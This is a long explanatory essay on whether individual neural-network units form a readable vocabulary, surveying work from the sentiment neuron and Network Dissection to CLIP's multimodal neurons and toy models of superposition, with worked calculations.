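# Neurons as words: whether the units of a neural network form a discrete vocabulary that people can read

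## What it would mean for a unit to be a word

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing long lists of numbers. A large language model produces hundreds of thousands of them for every piece of text it processes, and interpretability research tries to find out what they stand for. One old and attractive idea is that each number works like a word. Once somebody has worked out what each one means and recorded it in a dictionary, anyone can read the network's internal state by looking up the numbers that are large. Researchers have tried this on image networks and language models, and in 2026 they still disagree about how far it works.

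An early success came from OpenAI, where Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). The training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable. When the researchers checked which of the network's 4,096 internal units helped to sort reviews into positive and negative, one stood out. A threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier with access to all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. The network generated mostly praise when the unit's value was held at +1 and mostly complaints when it was held at −1.

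This "sentiment neuron" looks very much like a word for approval. But calling it a word involves several claims, and we need some terms to distinguish them.

### Units, directions and poles

A unit is one number that a network computes by a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. Its value on a given input is its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a unit that receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by its weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring unit receives the same values but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero. Units that compute side by side from the same inputs form a layer.

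A layer of four units might have activations (3, 4, 0, 1) on some input. Those four numbers, one per unit, describe the layer in its neuron basis. Weighted combinations of the activations can describe it just as completely. The weights (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the weights (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) give −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. Each such set of weights is a direction, and a single unit is a direction with one non-zero weight, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). The first two units, both fairly active, can therefore be described instead as one very active direction and one inactive one. When researchers claim that a direction represents some property of the input or of the computation, they call the property a feature. Units are words, in this sense, if features line up with single units. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that learn a large dictionary of directions,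 because they suspect that features do not line up this way.

A layer's activations can be described with infinitely many sets of axes, so there must be some reason to prefer the units. The usual reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares this with computer memory. Processors have operations that act on bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte instead of scattering it over memory. Functions that act on units may likewise make training more likely to put one feature in each unit. Researchers call axes favoured in this way a privileged basis. The argument establishes a tendency at most, and Olah adds that many neurons are hard to interpret individually.

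In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, "neuron" usually means a unit of an MLP layer. (The sentiment neuron is a cell in an older, recurrent design.) A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream, and its layers read from that vector and add to it. With x for the residual stream, a neuron of the original kind computes:

activation = max(0, w_in · x + b)

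addition to the stream = activation × w_out

Here w_in and w_out are lists of weights as long as x, b is a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The input weights determine what activates the neuron, and the output weights determine how its activity affects everything downstream. The activations are computed after the input weights are applied and before the output weights are. The layer then sums what all its neurons add, and the axes of that sum have no special status. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute part of the gap between neurons and their alternatives to earlier comparisons that used this summed output instead of the activations.

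Many recent models use a gated neuron instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated versions, found that they mostly predicted missing text better than the older kind, and declined to explain why, crediting "divine benevolence". Readability had nothing to do with the choice. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use the version called SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write one SwiGLU neuron, leaving out constants and normalisation, as:

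activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish stays close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. If the gate sum is 3, Swish gives about 2.86. An input sum of 2 then produces an activation of about 5.7, while an input sum of −2 produces about −5.7, which makes the neuron subtract its output weights from the stream instead of adding them. The gate also doesn't close completely when its sum is negative. With a gate sum of −1, Swish gives about −0.27, so an input sum of 2 produces a weak activation of the opposite sign, about −0.54.

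A gated neuron therefore has two poles, one positive and one negative, and each may have its own meaning. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate responds when a verb is due next and whose input and output weights both point along a direction for the word "review". When a verb is due, the neuron makes "review" more likely if it is already a likely candidate, and even less likely if the evidence is against it. They also note that flipping the signs of both the input and output weights changes the sign of the neuron's activations but not what it does, so which pole counts as positive is an accident of training.

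### Six tests

A unit deserves the name of a word to the extent that it passes six tests.

1. Discreteness: the unit is on or off, and how strongly it is on does not change what it stands for.
2. One meaning: a short description predicts when the unit is active on inputs that played no part in writing the description.
3. Separability: the unit stands for the same thing whichever other units are active.
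4. Coverage: the units, taken together, account for what the layer carries.
5. Use: later computation depends on the unit in the way that the description implies.
6. Sharing: other networks have the same entry, and people have a word for it or can learn one.

Nothing in a network's design favours neurons with discrete values. The sentiment neuron comes fairly close to having them. Radford and colleagues plotted its value at the end of each IMDB review and found two separate humps, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. Partway through a review, however, the value drifts up and down with the mood of the passage. A SwiGLU neuron's value has no upper limit, because its gate keeps rising almost linearly as its input grows. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that models trained with a gate that peaks and then falls back to zero perform about as well as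 SwiGLU models at the sizes tested. But suppressing the large gate values in SwiGLU models that were already trained made them worse, so those models had come to rely on differences in strength.

The analogy between neurons and words mostly holds if a stronger activation only adds emphasis. A neuron for snow could be more active for a blizzard and still be a neuron for snow. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, 2026) poses more of a problem for the analogy because it ties concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation. Intervening on only one range changed the target concept while damaging other concepts much less than silencing the whole neuron did. Where this holds, a moderate activation and a high activation of the same neuron are different words.

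People usually describe a unit by collecting the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Such a description tends to fit the inputs it came from, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The sentiment neuron did well on this kind of test, since its network had learned from product reviews and the threshold also worked on film reviews. A description can also predict a unit's activity without giving the unit one meaning, if the description is a list. Olah distinguishes a car detector from a "car and cat detector", whose activity "cars or cats" could predict perfectly. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that excite a neuron as a mixture of groups and looks for a separate explanation of each. That may well predict better, but it means treating the neuron as several words. For a gated neuron, it is fair to describe each pole separately, because the sign of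 the activation already tells a reader which of the two descriptions applies.

Separability matters more than its place in the list suggests. Olah argues for it by comparison with an engineer who takes apart a program without its source code. The engineer succeeds by dividing memory into variables that can be understood one at a time, because nobody could learn the meaning of every joint state of a large memory. The same holds for a layer. If a unit's meaning depends on its neighbours, the dictionary needs entries for combinations of units, and the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether meanings come one by one, as atomists hold, or only within a whole system, as holists do.

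The sentiment neuron covers little of what the network does. It holds nearly everything the network retains about sentiment, but it is one unit in 4,096, and a network that predicts text byte by byte must also keep track of spelling and topic. Researchers can measure coverage by counting the units that have a good description. They can also keep a chosen set of units, fix all the others at their average values, and measure how much of a behaviour survives. Arora and colleagues scale the result so that 1 means the whole behaviour and 0 means what remains when every unit is fixed at its average.

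The test of use is needed because a unit can track something that the rest of the network ignores. Researchers change the unit's activation and watch the output. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average, and steering sets it to a chosen value. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes this test in its example of a neuron for "blue". The neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it moves the output towards or away from blue things. Steering the sentiment neuron mostly worked, but one sample that Radford and colleagues generated with the neuron set to −1 opens with "Great little item" before it turns to complaint. They suspected that the cause was the training data, which held more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

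A vocabulary can be shared among networks and between networks and people. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where different networks arrive at the same algorithms, from strong universality, where they arrive at the same internal representations. A common dictionary needs strong universality, for which they find less support. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allow that people may have no name for it. A missing name is not always a serious obstacle. Feucht and Bau report a conjecture from work on language models that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, where a large one has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. English has no noun for capitals used in acronyms, but the category is easy to learn.

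### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

Neuroscientists had much of this argument half a century earlier. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the brain has "gnostic units", cells that fire only in the presence of a particular object or category. The name that stuck, "grandmother cell", came from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT. In it, a Russian neurosurgeon treats a man who wants to forget his overbearing mother by removing several thousand neurons that relate to her. The man wakes up with no notion of his mother, and the surgeon goes looking for the cells for "grandmother". Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* dates the telling to 1969. *Genealogy of the "grandmother cell"* (Gross, 2002) gives 1967 but also puts Konorski a few years ahead of Lettvin, which fits 1969 better. Each cell in the story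 has one meaning, but thousands of cells share that meaning, so even this exaggerated version of the idea does not require a single irreplaceable neuron for each person.

In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, Mumford (2020) describes the hypothesis in terms of a dictionary. In his account, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the primary visual cortex of cats in the 1960s and found that each neuron seemed to have a preferred stimulus, such as a bar at one spot on the retina. If every neuron were like that, a dictionary from neurons to stimuli and a complete recording would reveal what the animal was thinking. The programme ran into trouble in higher visual areas, where each cell responded in varying degrees to an enormous number of combinations of features, and the information seemed to lie in the joint firing of large populations.

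*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object, the deficit that Lettvin's surgeon produced. This suggests that the brain does not rely on grandmother cells, though a lesion would rarely destroy thousands of scattered cells and spare everything else. The idea had revived in 2005, when neuroscientists described a cell in the human hippocampus that fired for photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name. They could test only a limited set of pictures, so the cell may have had other triggers. Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, a member of the original team, has since come to doubt this line of work.

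People who build networks face the same question as a design choice. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) use the term "local representation" for a network with "one computing element for each entity"; the usual adjective now is "localist". They grant that local representations are easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge in it, but complain that this naturalness led many people to assume they were the best use of parallel hardware. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as one in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts.

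A distributed code can still be readable. New Savanna's *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks* (2023), a blog post, gives an example from linguistics. English has between 38 and 49 phonemes, depending on the variety, and Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle described them with 14 features, each present or absent. No single feature identifies a phoneme, but a feature such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, has a clear meaning that stays the same whatever the values of the other 13. A network with one unit for each feature would have a distributed code for phonemes and a localist code for features. Olah makes a similar point about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. One direction may represent singular versus plural and another large versus small, and he considers the embeddings distributed because these directions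 are independent. A network with no unit for "grandmother" may therefore still have units for properties that grandmothers share with other things.

### What ten units can name

The main argument against the localist scheme is its limited capacity. Ten units that can only be on or off can represent 10 things if each unit stands for one thing. If each thing has its own set of three active units, they can represent (10 × 9 × 8) / 6 = 120. If any pattern can stand for a thing, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024, counting the pattern with every unit off.

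When a code names more things with the same units, each unit's meaning becomes less specific. In the localist code, a reader who sees unit 7 on knows which thing is present. With sets of three, unit 7 is on for 36 of the 120 things, and with arbitrary patterns it is on for 512 of the 1,024. The Toronto slides recommend keeping each on/off neuron active half the time because this makes the code efficient, with the caveat that it may be inefficient for other purposes.

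One of those other purposes is representing several things at once. The localist code also has 1,024 states, one for each combination of the ten things, so a reader can always list which things are present. Sets of three are ambiguous when things are combined. For example, ten different pairs of things would turn on units 1 to 6. With arbitrary patterns, overlaying two patterns usually produces a third that stands for something else. A language model has to represent many properties of a word at the same time, so capacity alone is a poor guide to what training will produce. There are also intermediate schemes, including superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units as overlapping directions.

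### Ambiguous words and polysemantic neurons

Ordinary words would not pass all six tests either. As Barez and colleagues point out, "bank" can refer to a financial institution or to the side of a river, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding sentence. Although "bank" is clearly a word, on its own it fails the tests of one meaning and separability.

Linguists distinguish homonymy, where unrelated meanings share a form, as in "bank", from polysemy, where the senses are related. People, rivers and caves all have mouths, and someone who knows the first use can guess the others. Interpretability researchers borrowed the term polysemy for something closer to homonymy. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that is strongly active for at least two distinct concepts, and whose activation, when changed, affects the model's behaviour for both. In practice the concepts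 often seem unrelated. The blogger Scott Alexander has called ambiguity in words and in neurons "two totally different concepts", and New Savanna agrees.

The difference affects whether a neuron passes the test of one meaning. A neuron active for the mouths of people, rivers and caves could pass, because "openings that things go in or out of" covers all three and predicts new cases. People can describe a neuron with unrelated triggers only by listing them. But whether triggers are unrelated is a human judgement. Two triggers may share something that the network uses and nobody has noticed yet, in which case the neuron has one meaning that people have no word for. If the triggers share nothing, a reader can still sometimes tell which one is present by checking which other units are active, just as a listener uses the surrounding words to understand "bank". But the reader is then interpreting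 the pattern of units, so the single unit fails the test of separability.

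## Image-network units named from a fixed list of concepts

Deciding whether the things that activate a unit belong together takes human judgement, which is slow to apply to thousands of units and hard to compare between networks. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced most of that judgement with a score for how well each unit of an image network picked out each concept on a fixed list.

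They studied convolutional networks, then the standard design for recognising images. A unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of a single number. If a unit stands for lamps, its map should have high values where the lamps are and low values elsewhere.

### Scoring a unit

The list came from Broden, an image collection that the group compiled from five existing data sets. People had marked which pixels belong to which object, part or material, while textures and scenes had one label for the whole image. A program added colour names. The group combined synonyms and ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top" so that each label corresponds to an English word. A black pixel on a cat's left front leg therefore has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 concepts.

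To score a unit, the researchers run every image through the network and find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Then they compare the marked pixels with the pixels labelled for a concept:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

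IoU stands for intersection over union, both totalled over all the images that have labels of the relevant type. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit is named for the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 200 = 3,800, so the IoU is 200 / 3,800, or about 0.053, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. Yet 800 of its 1,000 marked pixels aren't on lamps, and it misses 2,800 lamp pixels. The cut-off is low partly because a unit can mark so few pixels. If a concept covered a tenth of all pixels, a unit that marked 0.5% of all pixels, every one correctly, would score only 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

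The threshold also converts every unit's activation to on or off before scoring, so a good score is no evidence that the unit itself is discrete.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors count once. A check with human raters better shows how many units have a suitable name. The researchers had trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. Raters confirmed human-written descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Raters accepted the automatic labels for 71% of those 194, or about 138 units (54% of the layer). A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the same calculation gives about 21 of 96 units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017),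 an extended version of the work, classifies 114 of the 194 units as object units, although the network's training labels named only scenes.

Some disagreements between the method's labels and people's descriptions matter for testing whether a unit has one meaning. The method labelled one unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as "horizontal lines". Both fit the images that activate the unit most, but only "horizontal lines" would lead us to expect a response to window blinds. A unit can also score badly because its concept isn't on the list.

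### What happens when the units are removed

A unit may match "snow" without the network using it to recognise snowy scenes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this in VGG-16, a deeper network trained on 365 kinds of scene. They scored its units against a longer list of 1,825 concepts, using a second network to label the pixels. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. On a separate set of photographs, a simple threshold on that unit told aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a fairly useful detector.

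Setting units to zero one at a time showed which ones mattered most for recognising a ski resort. The top four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four at zero, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the 20 most important units at zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 and zeroing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%.

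This is good evidence that the network uses these units, and the four labels make sense as parts of a ski resort. But the researchers chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy, not their names, so the result doesn't show that all 20 have readable meanings. The researchers did find that units important to many classes tended to match concepts better than units important to one class or none.

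They also changed units in a network that generates pictures. Setting 20 tree units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels from its outdoor church scenes, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, including where there had been a window, but not to trees or the sky. The effect of the door units thus depends on what else is active, so they pass the test of use more easily than the test of separability.

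### Rotating the axes

Perhaps most directions in a layer would match some concept. If so, a dictionary of units would have no advantage over a dictionary of random mixtures of units.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that most activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions in the same layer. In both a handwritten-digit network and AlexNet, which they tested on photographs, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images for a unit. In the digit network, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom of the digit, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer's activation space as a whole and not in individual units.

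Bau and colleagues addressed the disagreement experimentally by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, with every rotation in 256 dimensions equally likely. Each new axis is a weighted mixture of all the old units. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it before the next layer gives exactly the original outputs. If nameable directions were common, the rotated axes should match about as many concepts as the units did.

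When Bau and colleagues fully rotated the axes, the rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. They also tried partial rotations, and the number of concepts decreased as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and both lost many of their detectors. To check that a network can learn from rotated values, they froze the lower layers of a scene network, then reinitialised and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated values and 51.9% with the original ones.

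So two descriptions of a layer can be equally useful for classification even though one has about five times as many nameable axes. Training had aligned concepts with units more than chance would explain. The strength of this alignment depends on the training method. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate.

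The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different evidence. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the top images and gave no score. Zhou and colleagues show that top images can mislead. Their best rotated direction for heads had top images that looked consistent, yet its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit. The rotation experiment is therefore more convincing on whether units are better than random directions. But random directions are a weak baseline, since each one blends hundreds of units, and the experiment doesn't test whether carefully chosen directions would be more readable than units.

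Zhou and colleagues also found that tripling the last layer to 768 units produced many more distinct detectors with about the same accuracy. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added no significant number of concepts. They suggest that either AlexNet had reached its limit in separating concepts or further concepts wouldn't have helped it classify scenes.

Units' meanings also change when a network learns a new task. After Zhou and colleagues retrained the object network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept. Unit 15 switched from responding to white dogs to responding to waterfalls. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new concepts often shared a visual feature, such as colour or texture.

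### Descriptions without a fixed list

A program can avoid the limits of a fixed list by writing free-form descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a method that represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted. To train it, the researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks, showed each unit's image set to three people, and asked them what the highlighted regions had in common.

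The program could simply choose the description most likely to fit the images, but that favours bland phrases that fit almost anything. MILAN therefore subtracts part of a description's general popularity:

score(d) = log p(d | images) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here p(d | images) is the probability that a person would describe these images with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for a unit in general. Suppose these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05 for "objects", and 0.04 and 0.0001 for "grass near animals". With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70, and "grass near animals" scores −3.22 + 1.84 = −1.38. The specific description scores higher although it is less likely given the images.

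On networks not used to train MILAN, its descriptions were closer to human ones than Network Dissection's labels were. For an AlexNet trained to recognise objects, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24 on a measure of text similarity. MILAN could also describe things that the fixed list had no clear term for, such as splashes of water. But it misidentified brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a neuron active for dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods of this kind, notes that MILAN's reliance on its own hand-labelled data limits it on other tasks.

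The scores compare two texts about the same images, so they don't show that a description predicts the unit's activity on new images. The MILAN researchers present this part of the work as a sanity check, not as direct evidence that the tool is reliable.

### Neurons that add up in CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI network with two halves, one for images and one for text, trained to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined the last convolutional layer of the image half and found neurons that respond to a subject in several forms. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of someone in the costume, drawings of the character, pictures of the written word "spider" and actual spiders. By contrast, a face neuron in an older image network didn't respond significantly to drawings of faces or to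 text. The researchers compare CLIP's neurons to the Halle Berry cell.

They classified a sample of 50 neurons by hand and judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% had several meanings, each interpretable, and 6% had none that anyone could state. Some of the neurons with several meanings had meanings that seemed related. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which begin with the same letters, whereas the cat-and-car neuron of InceptionV1 has no such obvious link.

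What a neuron represents can depend on how strongly it activates. The researchers hand-labelled about 650 images for a Donald Trump neuron that appeared in every CLIP model they examined. More than 90% of the images that activated it most strongly, above 30 standard deviations, were related to Trump. It activated more weakly for associates such as Mike Pence, so a weaker activation meant a looser association. A neuron for one region of Africa did not follow this pattern. Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A label based only on the strongest activations would therefore misdescribe the more common ones.

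CLIP has far fewer emotion neurons than English has emotion words, so Goh and colleagues investigated how the image half handles the rest. If we ignore a few steps, CLIP scores an image against a caption as:

score ≈ x_image · (W x_text)

Here x_image lists the activations of the image neurons, x_text is the vector for the caption, and W is a table of learned weights. With the caption fixed, W x_text gives each image neuron a weight, which is how much its activity raises or lowers the score for that caption. The researchers put emotion words into three sentence frames, such as "i am feeling …", and computed the weights. They then fitted a regression that had to tell the emotions apart using few neurons, and removed by hand the neurons that respond to pairs of adjacent letters or words. The results look like definitions:

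- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- interested = question mark + heart
- inquisitive = question mark + shocked

This reuse makes the sums the best early evidence that units combine as words do. The "grumpy" unit appears in the sums for both jealousy and boredom, and seems to contribute the same thing each time. The sums also have some causal support. For each one, the researchers raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the emotion word rose.

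But the sums are short because the regression favoured short sums, and they are tidy partly because people cleaned them up. They include the neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others, which may be a small part of everything that affects the score. They are also better understood as lists of evidence than as definitions, because they contain associations from internet captions, some of them prejudiced. "Embarrassed" includes a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, "confident" includes one for being overweight, and "pressured" includes one for Asian culture. Finally, a sum has no grammar, so "success + grumpy" can't express that one person is grumpy about another person's success, which is much of what jealousy is.

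The researchers could not express every concept as a sum of neurons. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, reports that they found no San Francisco neuron and no clean combination such as "California" plus "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction in the model's activations or in some more complicated structure. This counts against the neurons on the test of coverage.

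The neurons' breadth can also lead CLIP to misclassify images. One neuron responds both to waste containers and to the written word "trash". When Goh and colleagues wrote "trash" several times across 1,000 test photographs, changing under 8% of the pixels, CLIP classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. So the network uses what the neuron stands for, but the neuron doesn't distinguish a bin from the word "trash". Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, still call CLIP's internal representations "dense and opaque". That could be true even if most single neurons have a plausible label, since a reader may not get far with labels alone when hundreds of neurons are active at once.

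### Neurons against learned directions

The rotation experiment did not show whether well-chosen directions would be more readable than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this on people. They recruited 481 participants online for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. The experiments used 80 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

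For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations on those images. This method approximates each image's activations as a sum of a few patterns with no negative entries. The researchers had it learn ten patterns, each a direction, and compared the neuron with the one that was most often the strongest on the 300 images.

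Each participant completed 40 trials, which tested either only neurons or only learned directions, one per trial. The right of the screen showed nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and the left showed nine contrasting images. The participant chose which of two new images in the middle shared a pattern with the images on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time.

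In the first experiment, the contrasting images on the left were ones with low activation, so people could succeed without seeing the pattern. If the left panel was full of monkeys and the right panel had none, a person could reject the query image that showed a monkey. For the other two experiments, the researchers therefore picked contrasting images with subjects similar to those on the right.

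| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Participants | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Low activation | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Low activation, similar subjects | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Low activation, similar subjects | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions scored higher than neurons in all three comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, the 76.2% correct for neurons means that people recognised the pattern in about 52% of trials, and the 85.1% for learned directions means about 70%. The gap in recognition is therefore about twice the gap in scores. On the same assumption, neurons had a recognisable pattern in more than half the trials, so they are far from meaningless.

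The learned directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and performance. The correlations for neurons were weaker and not significant. The learned directions influenced the networks' decisions about as much as the neurons did in ResNet50, and slightly more in VGG16.

ResNet50 and VGG16 were indistinguishable in readability when people judged neurons, but ResNet50 seemed more readable when they judged learned directions. Its directions were spread over more neurons, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater superposition.

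Colin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the subjects only partly removed the shortcut in the task. The task also used only images at the extremes of activation, where Szegedy and colleagues had found that even random directions look coherent. Each dictionary had ten entries learned from the images that most activated one neuron, so no participant had to read a whole layer with a single dictionary.

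## The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts

In Colin and colleagues' experiments, people seem to have recognised a pattern in only about half of the neuron trials. In the other trials, some neurons may have had no single pattern to recognise, because a neuron can respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is unit 55 of layer 4e (4e:55) in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. The unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

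In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented this neuron, 4e:55, as a problem for their own approach. After thousands of hours studying single neurons, they believed that the typical neuron was understandable. But they denied that 4e:55 responds to "some commonality of cars and cat faces". Their evidence came from feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to raise a neuron's activation, so everything in the final image is there because it helped raise the activation. The images for 4e:55 showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

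A neuron like this is hard to define, and it makes the neurons connected to it harder to interpret too. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, described the cat-and-car neuron as one that "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

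Olah and colleagues also proposed an explanation for such neurons. In layer 4c, one neuron (4c:447 in OpenAI's Microscope, a public tool for browsing units) detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The researchers found no equally pure car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron fed several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network had mixed cars into other neurons, presumably to save neurons for more important tasks, and called this superposition. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together.

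### Five features in two units

A set of units can represent more things than it has units if each thing has its own pattern of activity, but the patterns may become ambiguous when several things are present at once. It was not obvious that training would ever produce such a code. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect every weight.

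They made up the features themselves. An input is a list of numbers, x, with one number for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a smaller number of units, h, and then rebuild it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

W is a table of weights, and its column i is the direction that stores feature i. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a constant from the list b, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

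L = sum of Iᵢ × (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

With five features and two units, the number of features the network kept depended on sparsity. When all the features were always on, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When only one feature in a pair is on, the other's reading is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the two interfere only when both are on. At 90% sparsity the network kept all five features, and their directions formed a pentagon.

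The pentagon is easy to work through by hand if we give every direction length 1, set b to zero and place feature 1 along unit 1. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart. A feature's weight on unit 1 is the cosine of its angle, and its weight on unit 2 is the sine.

| Feature | Angle | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 | Readout with feature 1 on | Readout with features 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
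| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |

Unit 1 has no single meaning. An activation of 0.31 could come from feature 2 fully on, feature 5 fully on, or feature 1 on at about a third of its strength. Rotating the pentagon doesn't fix this, because at most one of the five directions can be perpendicular to a given unit. Every unit therefore responds to at least four of the features.

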